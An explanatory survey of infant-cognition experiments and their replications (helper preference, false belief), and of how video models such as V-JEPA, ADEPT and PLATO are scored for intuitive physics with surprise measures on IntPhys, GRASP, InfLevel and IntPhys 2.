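The largest test is ManyBabies 4, run by a consortium of laboratories that all carry out the same infant experiment. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old in 37 laboratories, and included 567 in the analysis. Among infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. These percentages imply that at least 300 of the infants saw the climber, so a true preference of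 even 60% would very probably have shown up. The researchers excluded a large share of the infants they tested (44%), but there is no obvious reason why exclusions would hide a preference for the helper.

Hamlin and Wynn also found a preference for the helper in 2011 with a different show, in which a puppet tries to open a box to get a toy. In that study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat the result, in which 62.5% and 50% chose the helper. In the newest attempt, *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?* (Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2026), 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper, according to FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, an entry in a database of replications.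 Neither result differed significantly from chance, but samples this small could easily miss a modest preference, so the evidence against the box result is weaker than the evidence against the hill result.

Defenders of the original finding point out that ManyBabies 4 showed infants a video instead of live puppets. The psychologist Madeline Reinecke, in Interaksyon's *Are we moral blank slates at birth?* (2025), suggests that this could have changed how infants engaged with the characters. This is possible, but Margoni and Surian found no difference between live and video shows, and Woo and Hamlin got a positive result with a video. Reinecke also reports that Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against concluding too quickly that the 2007 finding was wrong. Hamlin herself was the senior author of the ManyBabies 4 paper, so a hostile or careless replication is not a plausible explanation.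 McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say it is hard to tell whether the null result was due to the phenomenon, the choice of method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

A better defence is that infants can notice the difference between helping and hindering without preferring the helper. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* describes a study in which infants who had lost interest in an actor looked longer again when the actor switched from helping to hindering, or the reverse. In another study it describes, infants saw two identical-looking agents one at a time, one helping and the other hindering, and inferred that two individuals were behind a screen. Neither result depends on infants liking anyone, so the failure of the reaching test does not count against either.

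Some newer evidence of a preference comes from *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, in which infants looked longer at a helper than at a hinderer. The researchers suggest that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach, and that their show, about a ball, may produce a larger effect than the hill or box shows. But infants look longer at things for many reasons besides liking them. A preference for helpers might also have little to do with goals. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, points out that infants are sensitive to imitation, synchronised movement and displays of positive emotion, and that earlier studies had not clearly controlled for these cues.

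### False beliefs

People act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. From about the age of four, children can answer questions about what someone with a false belief will do. In one well-known task, which Zimmer describes in a dissertation on how children understand other minds, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it.

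In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon gave fifteen-month-olds a nonverbal test. An actor hid a toy in one of two places, and the toy moved to the other while she was away. Infants looked longer when she searched where the toy really was than when she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants expect people to act on their beliefs, including false ones.

Infants might instead rely on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which requires no concept of belief. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* proposes an even simpler explanation, that infants take more interest in events someone else is watching and so better remember where the toy was while the actor was present. A search somewhere else would conflict with that stronger memory, and infants would look longer without having predicted anything about the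 actor.

Another group of studies recorded where children looked before a person acted. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked ahead to where a person wrongly believed an object was. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find this in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then tested 160 toddlers with the original materials and with two of the original authors on the team. Even when no false belief was involved, only about half of the toddlers looked ahead to the right place. If toddlers do not predict the action, the test cannot show whether they understand the belief behind it.

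Some studies have found evidence that infants and toddlers are sensitive to agents' false beliefs. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, distinguished an agent with a false belief from one with a true belief. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judge agents by what they meant to do, even when a false belief leads to a different outcome. But Woo's test depends on toddlers' preferences among agents, which have been hard to replicate in simpler cases. Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) surveyed 65 published and unpublished studies and counted more failed and partial replications than successful ones.

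ManyBabies 2 set out to resolve this with a team that included researchers from both successful and failed studies, among them Baillargeon. It first tested whether toddlers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who does not, which is an easier question than false belief. The animation showed one animal chasing another. The chased animal entered a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two exits and hid in a box there. The chaser followed it in, and an eye tracker recorded which exit participants looked at before the chaser came out. In the test, the hiding animal moved from one box to the other, and the chaser either saw where it went or was away throughout.

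In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The full manuscript, in Zimmer's dissertation, gives a statistical model from which the following averages can be calculated.

| Share of looking at the end nearest the hidden animal | Chaser knew where it was | Chaser did not know |
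|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The researchers predicted that both adults and toddlers would look less at the correct end when the chaser did not know where the animal was. Adults behaved as predicted, but toddlers looked more at that end. The toddlers may have been looking towards the hidden animal without considering the chaser. This would explain why they passed the practice trials, in which the chaser always came out on the hidden animal's side, but not why they looked more at that side when the chaser was ignorant. Zimmer thinks a flaw in the animation is a plausible reason, because the chaser was away for longer in that condition and the sequence of events may have been too demanding.

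ManyBabies 2 therefore does not show that toddlers cannot represent knowledge, and it did not test false belief. But if toddlers do not pass the easier test, there is little reason to trust a result in which they pass a harder test of the same kind.

### How well the findings have held up

Researchers who build tests for AI models often copy these designs, so weaknesses in the infant findings can also weaken the model tests. Woodward's finding is the most secure. Many laboratories have found that infants look longer when a reach or a similar action ends at a different object than when it takes a different path. The evidence is good from about six months, but only for looking time, not for prediction. The next most secure finding is that infants expect agents to act efficiently, which several designs support at nine and twelve months. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations for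 testing infants and models, includes versions of both experiments.

Evidence on the separate cues to agency is weaker because it comes mostly from small experiments that each used a different made-up agent. It would be risky to assume that any one cue is enough for infants, let alone a model, to treat an animated shape as an agent.

The ability to notice a switch from helping to hindering ranks below these but above a preference for helpers. It is also easier to test in a model than that preference, because a surprise score can measure whether the model detects the switch but not which character it prefers.

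Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief result ranks lower still, because it has reasonable alternative explanations and ManyBabies 2 did not test it directly. The preference for helpers in the hill experiment and toddlers' looking ahead on the basis of a false belief rank lowest, since both failed in large replications that included some of the original authors. If a model fails a test based on either of these two findings, that is no evidence that it lacks something infants have.

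## How surprise is measured in a model

Researchers measure a video model's surprise by its prediction error, since a model has no looking time. The model receives the start of a video and predicts what comes next, and its surprise score is the gap between the prediction and the real continuation. The score can also be high when nothing odd happens, because some ordinary motion, such as leaves blowing about, is unpredictable. Researchers therefore compare the scores for an impossible video and a matched possible one, much as psychologists compare infants' looking times.

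### From errors to a pass or a fail

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* sets out the calculation that Meta's researchers used for V-JEPA. The model takes in a few frames, called the context, and its predictor produces a description of the frames that follow. The encoder then describes the frames that the video really contains. Both descriptions are lists of numbers, p for the predicted one and a for the actual one, and the surprise at time t adds up the differences between them, ignoring their signs:

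S(t) = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + |p₃ − a₃| + …

The same formula works for a pixel predictor, with colour values in place of the learned description. The researchers then move the context forward by two frames and repeat the calculation until the end of the video. They take either the mean or the maximum of these errors as the video's score. The pair score is the impossible video's score minus the possible video's score, and the model passes if this difference is above zero. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the model passes.

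The choice between mean and maximum surprise can change the result. In this invented example, a ball rolls behind a screen, which drops at the third step to show either the ball or an empty floor.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible video | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Impossible video | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

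The error jumps when the floor turns out to be empty. It then falls below the error for the possible video, because an empty floor is easier to predict than one with a ball on it. The model fails if the pair score uses the mean error (−0.01) but passes if it uses the maximum error (+0.13).

The mean dilutes the surprise from a brief violation, while the maximum can come from an unrelated spike, such as when a new object enters the picture. On IntPhys, a set of test videos described below, Meta's researchers found that the mean worked better for comparing pairs of videos and the maximum for judging videos one at a time.

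Judging single videos is harder because some scenes are harder to predict. If a possible video of a cluttered room produces errors of 0.50 throughout, it will get a higher surprise score than the impossible video in the table. Within a pair, both videos have the same clutter, so it doesn't affect the comparison. V-JEPA's mean surprise on the object permanence videos was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller gap than the typical spread among videos of the same kind. Using the maximum instead of the mean widened the gap to about 0.03. A model can therefore have high pairwise accuracy even when the difference is too small to identify an impossible video without its partner.

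Researchers must also decide how much earlier video to give the model as context. If the context begins after a ball has gone behind a screen, nothing in it shows that there was a ball. On IntPhys, V-JEPA processed 16 frames at a time, or about two seconds of video, which the researchers had to divide between context and prediction. A longer context reaches further back but leaves fewer frames to predict.

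For most of their tests, the researchers tried several context lengths and kept the one that gave the best result for each principle. This shows what a model can do under favourable settings, but it also raises the score, because some settings will do better by luck. The researchers point out that nobody tells an infant which principle is being tested. When they used one context length throughout, V-JEPA's results fell only a little.

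### Making single frames useless

A model could pass without any idea of permanence if impossible videos simply contained stranger pictures. In Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, the designers prevent this by crossing the beginnings and endings of their videos. One beginning shows one object and another shows two. A screen then rises and hides everything, and when it comes down there are again either one or two objects. The four combinations are:

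- one object, then one object (possible)
- two objects, then two objects (possible)
- one object, then two objects (impossible)
- two objects, then one object (impossible)

Every beginning and every ending appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one, with identical pixels. If a model's error depended only on the current frame, the two possible videos would have the same total error, and therefore the same mean error, as the two impossible ones.

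If each video is scored by its largest error, a network can pass without any memory of earlier frames. Suppose its error is 1 for any frame with one object and 2 for any frame with two. The largest errors are then 1 and 2 in the two possible videos, and 2 and 2 in the impossible ones, so the network passes. Riochet and colleagues score each video by its least plausible frame, which amounts to using the largest error, so their procedure has this weakness in principle. The weakness does not seem to have helped their own networks, which performed at chance when the screen hid the change.

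IntPhys has three blocks of tests, which cover object permanence, shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity. Each block contains 18 kinds of scene, which differ in whether the violation happens in view or behind a screen, whether there are one, two or three objects, and how the objects move. The hardest scenes contain two violations that undo each other. An object may vanish and later return, so comparing the first and last frames doesn't reveal the violations. The main test has 200 versions of each kind of scene. IntPhys also supplies 15,000 training videos that show only possible events.

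The relative error rate is how often a model gives the impossible videos in a matched set a higher total plausibility than the possible ones. The absolute error rate compares possible and impossible videos across all scenes, so the model must also handle differences in difficulty between scenes.

Riochet and colleagues first tried to predict pixels, but their networks could not produce convincing motion. They switched to predicting maps that label each pixel as background, screen or object. When an object appeared or disappeared in plain view, one network got the relative comparison wrong only 7% of the time. When this happened behind a screen, its error rate was 52%, no better than guessing. The maps distinguished objects from background but not one object from another, which was evidently not enough information for the hidden events.

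Adults who rated the same videos one at a time also made many mistakes. Their error rate for object permanence was 18% in plain view and 30% behind a screen, and for continuity it was 28% and 47%. A model can therefore match adults on hidden breaks in continuity and still perform poorly. The adults each rated 40 videos in about seven minutes for one dollar, which may explain some of their errors. Later models have largely mastered the original benchmark, which *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes as saturated.

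### Wider and more natural tests

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) covers more principles than IntPhys, adding solidity, gravity, support, collision and inertia, among others. It adapts 16 infant-style tests of eight concepts, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos made with a game engine. Because GRASP is designed for vision-language models, the model must answer yes or no to whether a single video is plausible. An easier level tests whether the model can identify colours, shapes and directions of movement, because a model that cannot detect which way a ball rolled cannot judge its path. Adults answered about 80% of the plausibility questions correctly.

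Researchers have turned GRASP into a paired test for surprise scores, but its videos are not matched as closely as those in IntPhys. Meta's researchers found that untrained networks with random weights could sometimes score well by using accidental differences between the two kinds of video. These networks averaged 58% on the support tests, which is a better baseline than 50% because they had learned nothing about support.

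InfLevel contains simulated videos and videos filmed in an infant laboratory. It tests the principles of continuity, solidity and gravity. Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, describe a gravity test in which someone shows a cup that has either a solid bottom or a hole, and then drops an object into it. The object should stay in the cup with the solid bottom and fall through the one with the hole. Pairing each cup with each outcome gives a set of four videos, as in IntPhys, but here the model has to remember what the bottom of the cup looked like. A model that can process only a few seconds of video may fail because it no longer has that information.

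AI2, the institute that released InfLevel, prohibits training models on it, because the test would then measure what a model can learn instead of what it already expects. *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs, Yuile and colleagues, 2022) reports 60 experiments on the visual systems of the time, which performed at or near chance on all three principles.

Even when frames are perfectly matched, a model's surprise at an impossible event may reflect unusual motion rather than the violation of physics. A teleporting object, for example, breaks the laws of physics but also moves in a way that is rare in ordinary video. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* proposes flipping videos to separate these two explanations. A left-right flip keeps the physics intact, while an up-down flip makes dropped objects fall upwards, and neither changes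 the low-level motion statistics. If a model's surprise rises only for the up-down flip, those statistics alone cannot explain the increase.

### ADEPT and simulated objects

The first models to do well on a broad range of these tests had objects built in. Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, presented ADEPT in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019). ADEPT works much like the game engine that Ullman and Tenenbaum had proposed as an account of infants' knowledge.

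ADEPT first converts each frame into a list of objects, with an approximate shape, position and velocity for each. It discards most details, so a truck and a duck are represented in much the same way. A physics engine then moves the objects forward in time, many times with small variations, to produce a range of possible next states. ADEPT compares these with the next frame, and the less probable the frame is, the greater the surprise. Ullman explains in MIT News' *Helping machines perceive some laws of physics* that the engine keeps an object in its list after the object goes behind a wall. If the wall comes down and nothing is there, the list no longer matches the frame.

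Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios, several copied from infant experiments, including the rotating screen and the object that passes between two screens without appearing in the gap. ADEPT ordered 79% of pairs correctly, while three networks without built-in physics scored 63%, 57% and 47%. Only ADEPT scored above chance in every scenario, although one of the networks scored 84% to ADEPT's 73% on the longer version of the rotating-screen test.

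One of the comparison networks scored 29% on a test in which an object crosses a hidden area too quickly. This is well below chance, which means the network's errors tended to be larger for the possible version than for the impossible one. The possible version ended with two objects and the impossible version with one, and the second object may have given the network more to get wrong. ADEPT's videos lacked IntPhys's exact matching of frames, so comparisons between the models partly reflect how each responded to such differences.

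ADEPT also failed in some scenes where an object ended up on the far side of a solid wall. It detected the object in the correct place, but its belief state still put the object on the near side. ADEPT compared the two positions by straight-line distance, ignoring the wall. Because they were close together, it treated the mismatch as a small perceptual error. An infant who expects solid things to block one another should not make this mistake.

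The researchers also asked 60 adults to rate their surprise at 64 of the videos. ADEPT came close to the adults' accuracy in six of the eight scenarios. After the researchers retrained the part that identifies objects, it got 73% on the object permanence block of IntPhys. Coarse object descriptions and simulation are therefore enough for many of the tests. But the researchers had written object permanence into the physics engine, so ADEPT did not learn it by watching.

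### PLATO and a comparison without objects

PLATO, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, learned its physics from video, but each training frame came with masks that marked which pixels belonged to each object. PLATO compressed every masked object into a code of 16 numbers and kept a separate memory for each one. It learned to predict the next set of codes from the earlier ones, taking into account how the objects affected one another. To calculate surprise, the researchers turned the predicted codes back into pictures and added up the squared pixel errors over the whole video.

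The Physical Concepts dataset has 300,000 training videos of objects rolling, falling, colliding and going into containers. Its tests cover continuity, solidity, object persistence, unchangeableness (objects keep their features) and directional inertia (a ball bounces off a block at the proper angle). As in IntPhys, the designers made impossible videos by joining the beginning of one possible video to the ending of another. They went further than IntPhys by joining them at a frame that both videos share. Every pair of neighbouring frames in an impossible video therefore also occurs in a possible one, so a model that only compares each frame with the one before it cannot succeed.

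The most informative result is a comparison with a "flat" model, which compressed the whole scene into a single code of 128 numbers. PLATO had eight slots of 16 numbers each, so both models had the same room for describing a frame, and the flat model had about four million more adjustable parameters for predicting what came next. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points, with these average accuracies:

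| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

The flat model's result for inertia varied so much between training runs that it may have been due to chance (p = 0.065). PLATO also scored above chance on three of ADEPT's scenarios without further training, even though the scenarios contained shapes it had never seen, such as rabbits and bowling pins.

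PLATO's prediction system needed only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours of footage, to do well, but the system that produced the object codes had already trained on images from all 300,000 videos. PLATO showed no effect when it had object codes but no training in prediction, so its knowledge of physics did not come from the codes alone.

These results are good evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps a network learn how things behave. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far", and took PLATO's advantage as support for the findings on babies. That conclusion is a little too strong, because PLATO was given masks that marked which pixels formed each object, and their fixed order identified the same object from one frame to the next. An infant watching a ball come out from behind a screen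 has to work out both. The results show what a learner can do once it can pick out and track objects, but not how an infant or a model comes to do so.

The comparison also doesn't prove that a network needs separate slots for objects. In earlier trials, when the training videos looked more like the tests, the flat model came much closer to PLATO. Built-in objects may mainly help a model apply what it has learned to unfamiliar events, and a flat model with far more varied training might not need them.

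A model with built-in structure can also learn the wrong physics. *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* describes a network that uses labelled features and rules and can learn an alternative physical reality. By contrast, the eleven-month-olds in Baillargeon and DeJong's lessons did not learn a reversed rule about support.

### What carries over from infants to models

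The logic of the matched pair carries over almost unchanged, and so does the need for controls that rule out simpler explanations.

Familiarisation, which sets up an infant's expectations before the test, works less well with models. Researchers normally keep a model's parameters fixed during testing, so an earlier video has no effect unless it is still in the context. A video outside the context therefore can't bias the model toward the movement it showed. The training videos could still create a similar bias if they contained many more examples of one movement than of another.

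Models also have no equivalent of boredom. Infants' shift from preferring the familiar to preferring the new complicated the rotating-screen results, and in the widely used account that *ManyBabies 5* examines, it comes later for more difficult displays. A model's error has a more fixed meaning, since the same video gives the same score every time if nothing in the model or its context changes.

A model processes the whole frame, so it can't miss a violation by looking away, as an infant can. But its error also covers the whole frame, so small mistakes about the texture of the floor can outweigh a large mistake about a small ball. To find out which mistakes produced the total error, researchers have to map where in the frame it arose.

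An infant sees a test event only a few times, because each viewing changes what the infant expects, so psychologists average over many infants to reduce noise. Researchers can show a model thousands of videos and repeat the test exactly. Using many videos measures one model precisely, but it can't replace testing many separately trained models. PLATO was tested on 5,000 sets of videos per concept, but with only five training runs. Researchers can also try different context lengths and scoring rules on the same videos until one works, so they should fix these choices before the test or make them using separate videos.

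## Surprise scores of general video models

ADEPT had objects built in, and PLATO's training videos came with masks that marked them. V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling things, with no objects marked, and nothing in its design separates one object from another. If such a model scores well on the same tests, built-in objects aren't necessary to pass them.

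### How V-JEPA learns

A training clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. The software cuts it into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. One training step then goes as follows:

1. A random mask hides several regions of the picture. Each region stays hidden for the whole clip, so the model can't fill it in by copying from a neighbouring frame.
2. The encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are its description of them.
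3. The predictor uses these lists to produce a description of each hidden block.
4. A second encoder processes the complete clip, and its descriptions of the hidden blocks serve as the correct answers.
5. The software adds up the differences between the predicted and correct descriptions, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to make the total smaller.

The second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first. After each step, the software moves the copy's parameters slightly towards those of the encoder:

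new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × encoder

At the start of training α is 0.998, so the copy moves 0.2% of the way toward the encoder at each step. By the end α is 1 and the copy stops changing. Without something like this, the encoder and predictor could reduce the error to zero by giving every block the same description. The slow copy makes this harder because changes to the encoder affect the target descriptions only gradually.

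V-JEPA predicts descriptions instead of pixels, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. The model is not trained directly to predict the future, because the mask hides the same regions in every frame. To get a surprise score, researchers hide the later frames instead and compare the model's prediction with what the video shows.

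### Meta's results

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta report that V-JEPA's pairwise accuracy on three sets of test videos was 98% for IntPhys, 66% for GRASP and 62% for InfLevel. No other model they tested clearly beat untrained networks on all three.

Another of the models was VideoMAEv2, which also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos but predicts pixels. The researchers also showed pairs of videos to two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which video was impossible. Qwen gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Gemini failed to choose in 10–15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. All three models scored only slightly above untrained networks. Developers have long since replaced both vision-language models, so these results are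 weak evidence about current ones.

IntPhys also has a private test set with 3,600 videos for each principle. V-JEPA got fewer than 1% of the pairs in this set wrong. It also did slightly better than the paid online raters at judging single videos, with an error rate of 19% for object permanence compared with their 24%. A version with about half as many parameters had an error rate of 40% on the same task but still got nearly all the pairs right. Model size seems to matter much more for judging single videos than for comparing pairs.

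To compare principles, Garrido and colleagues trained this smaller version five times on instructional videos and tested it against 20 untrained networks. Training made a statistically significant difference on these tests:

| Test set | Principle | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 84% | 52% |
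| GRASP | Support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72% | 53% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. The InfLevel failures mean little, because V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, too few to cover both the demonstration of the cup and the later drop. When the researchers relabelled these videos so that the demonstration no longer mattered, V-JEPA's accuracy rose. The untrained networks' accuracy also rose, which suggests that the relabelled pairs differed in ways unrelated to physics.

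The GRASP result for solidity is harder to dismiss. V-JEPA did best on support and showed no sign of having learned solidity, whereas infants respond to violations of solidity early and learn about support in stages. V-JEPA therefore did not acquire the same set of principles as a young infant. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects may not interact often enough in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to find out how they interact.

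### What the training needs

Garrido and colleagues then changed the training one part at a time. The type of mask had little effect on the IntPhys score. Hiding 90% of the blocks at random lowers V-JEPA's scores on standard tests of recognising actions by about 20 points, but it lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5. Hiding the end of each clip as well, which gives the model practice at predicting the future, seemed to make its score slightly worse.

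The type of video mattered more. Instructional videos gave the best results, and clips of sports and other activities gave results above chance. A model trained only on Something-Something, a collection of clips of people throwing, covering and moving things, stayed close to chance, even though those clips seem the most relevant to physics. A shortage of video can't fully explain this. The collection has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, probably more than 150 hours in total, and 128 hours of instructional video were enough for over 70% accuracy on every IntPhys principle.

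Those 128 hours are not comparable to 128 hours of an infant's life, because the model went through them about 2,000 times. The researchers kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video. Larger models tended to do better, but one with only 115 million parameters scored above 85%.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA succeeds because it predicts in a learned representation space. They also conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning method, without built-in core knowledge.

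Later results count against the first conclusion. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, makes its predictions in a compressed code designed for reproducing pixels. In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) found that it scored about as well as V-JEPA on IntPhys. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists the Cosmos scores as 99.5% on IntPhys, 60.1% on GRASP and 44.8% on InfLevel. It also tested models in which a fixed encoder that had learned by filling in pixels replaced V-JEPA's slowly updated copy, and these reached up to 95.8% on IntPhys. A high score on IntPhys therefore doesn't require learning the descriptions and the predictions together. These results give some support to the second conclusion, because neither Cosmos nor the models with the fixed encoder have built-in objects.

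### How much the settings matter

Garrido and colleagues raised V-JEPA's scores only slightly by choosing the best context length for each principle. The single length that worked best overall was two frames, from which the model had to predict the next 14. At the frame rate used for IntPhys, the model was predicting almost two seconds of video from about a quarter of a second.

This affects what the score can show about object permanence. If the ball is still in view during those two frames, the model can predict its whole trip behind the screen at once, without having to keep track of a ball that was already hidden. The researchers suspect that V-JEPA is better at predicting over a long stretch than at remembering something from the start of its context.

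Other evaluations have produced quite different scores for the same models. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), an unmodified V-JEPA model scored 50.7% on GRASP with a single context length, compared with the 66% that Meta reported. The model version and clip length, among other things, may also have differed, so the choice of context length may not explain the whole gap. Cosmos scored 99.5% on IntPhys in one evaluation and 85.4% in another. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same team tested both in the same way.

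### IntPhys 2

Meta's researchers built *IntPhys 2* because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the original IntPhys. The new test covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). It keeps the original's sets of four matched videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick on it, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. Only two of the four combinations are possible, the ball rolling straight on when the path is clear and changing course when the brick is there.

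The scenes are much more realistic than those in earlier tests, with detailed backgrounds, moving shadows and natural lighting. Every violation happens out of view, either behind an object or while the camera is briefly turned away. Objects also stay hidden for longer than before. The main set has 1,012 videos, and another 344 form a held-out set whose answers Meta keeps private.

Three people rated the plausibility of each video on a four-point scale, after watching ten ordinary videos to get used to the style. The researchers counted the majority verdict. These are the accuracies for people and some of the models:

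| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not tested | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The comparison favours the models in two ways. People judged one video at a time, while the video predictors ranked a pair, which is easier. For the main set, the researchers also reported each model's best result from several settings. V-JEPA 2 ranked 97 of the 172 held-out pairs correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

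V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% could be due more to poor memory than to a poor grasp of physics. It processes 16 frames at a time, so researchers must either skip many frames, which makes motion jerky, or risk losing the moment when the object was last in view. But object permanence also requires remembering objects over long gaps, and infants can do this to some extent. Camera movement is probably not the main problem, because V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did no better on videos from a fixed camera.

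More training video did not help either in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, where V-JEPA models stayed between 50% and 54%. The surprise score might be a poor measure of what the models have learned, but classifiers trained on their internal states don't do much better. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), such classifiers scored only about 55–68% on IntPhys 2, both for video generators and for encoders like V-JEPA's.

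These results show that a model can solve the simple version of a test almost perfectly and still be close to guessing on a realistic one. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the newest models would do. Anyone can submit results on the held-out videos to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which gives the human score of 92.44% for comparison.

### Physics or motion

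In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod tested V-JEPA on videos turned upside down, which breaks their physics, and on mirrored videos, which still obey physics. Comparing the two can show whether a model reacts to physics or only to unusual motion. They also played videos backwards, which can make objects start moving for no reason.

On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as it should for a model that had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, its surprise rose only for mirrored videos. This is especially puzzling because Meta's training procedure mirrors clips at random, so left and right should make no difference to the model. The researchers report the direction of these effects but not their size, and a tiny response to mirroring would matter less than a large one.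 Even so, this control does not support the idea that V-JEPA got its near-perfect score on IntPhys by learning physics.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) designed a more direct test for V-JEPA 2. They simulated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Physically, the ball can stop only on the platform and keep falling only through the gap. Each motion was identical in both settings, so only the presence of the platform determined whether it was possible.

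V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was a platform. This was the right answer over the gap but the wrong one on the platform. Perhaps a sudden stop is harder to predict than a steady fall. A model like this would do very well on a test in which the impossible object always stays up and the possible one always falls, so V-JEPA's 98% for support on GRASP should be treated with caution.

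Changes unrelated to physics also affected V-JEPA 2's prediction error. On another set of videos, a uniform change of colour or brightness lowered the error, and replacing a clip with one frame repeated throughout usually raised it. The second result is weaker evidence because a frozen frame may leave an object hanging in mid-air, which would itself violate physics. The platform experiment is the strongest evidence here against treating prediction error as surprise about physics, although it covers only one type of scene and Hristov and colleagues did not run it on the original V-JEPA.

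### Where the surprise occurs

A model can also pass the usual whole-frame test because of errors in the background. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error only where and when a violation becomes visible. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they found the first frame in which the relevant object differed. They then marked the parts of each later frame where it differed and compared the errors only in those parts.

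They tried this on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset, with a small V-JEPA that they had trained on video from children's head cameras. The results for an early stage of its training were:

| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct by both scores | 47 |
| Correct only by the local score | 24 |
| Correct only by the whole-frame score | 19 |
| Wrong by both scores | 60 |

The two scores produced different results on 43 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the error was higher for the impossible video in the relevant part of the frame but lower elsewhere, which reversed the overall result. In another, the model passed only because of the background.

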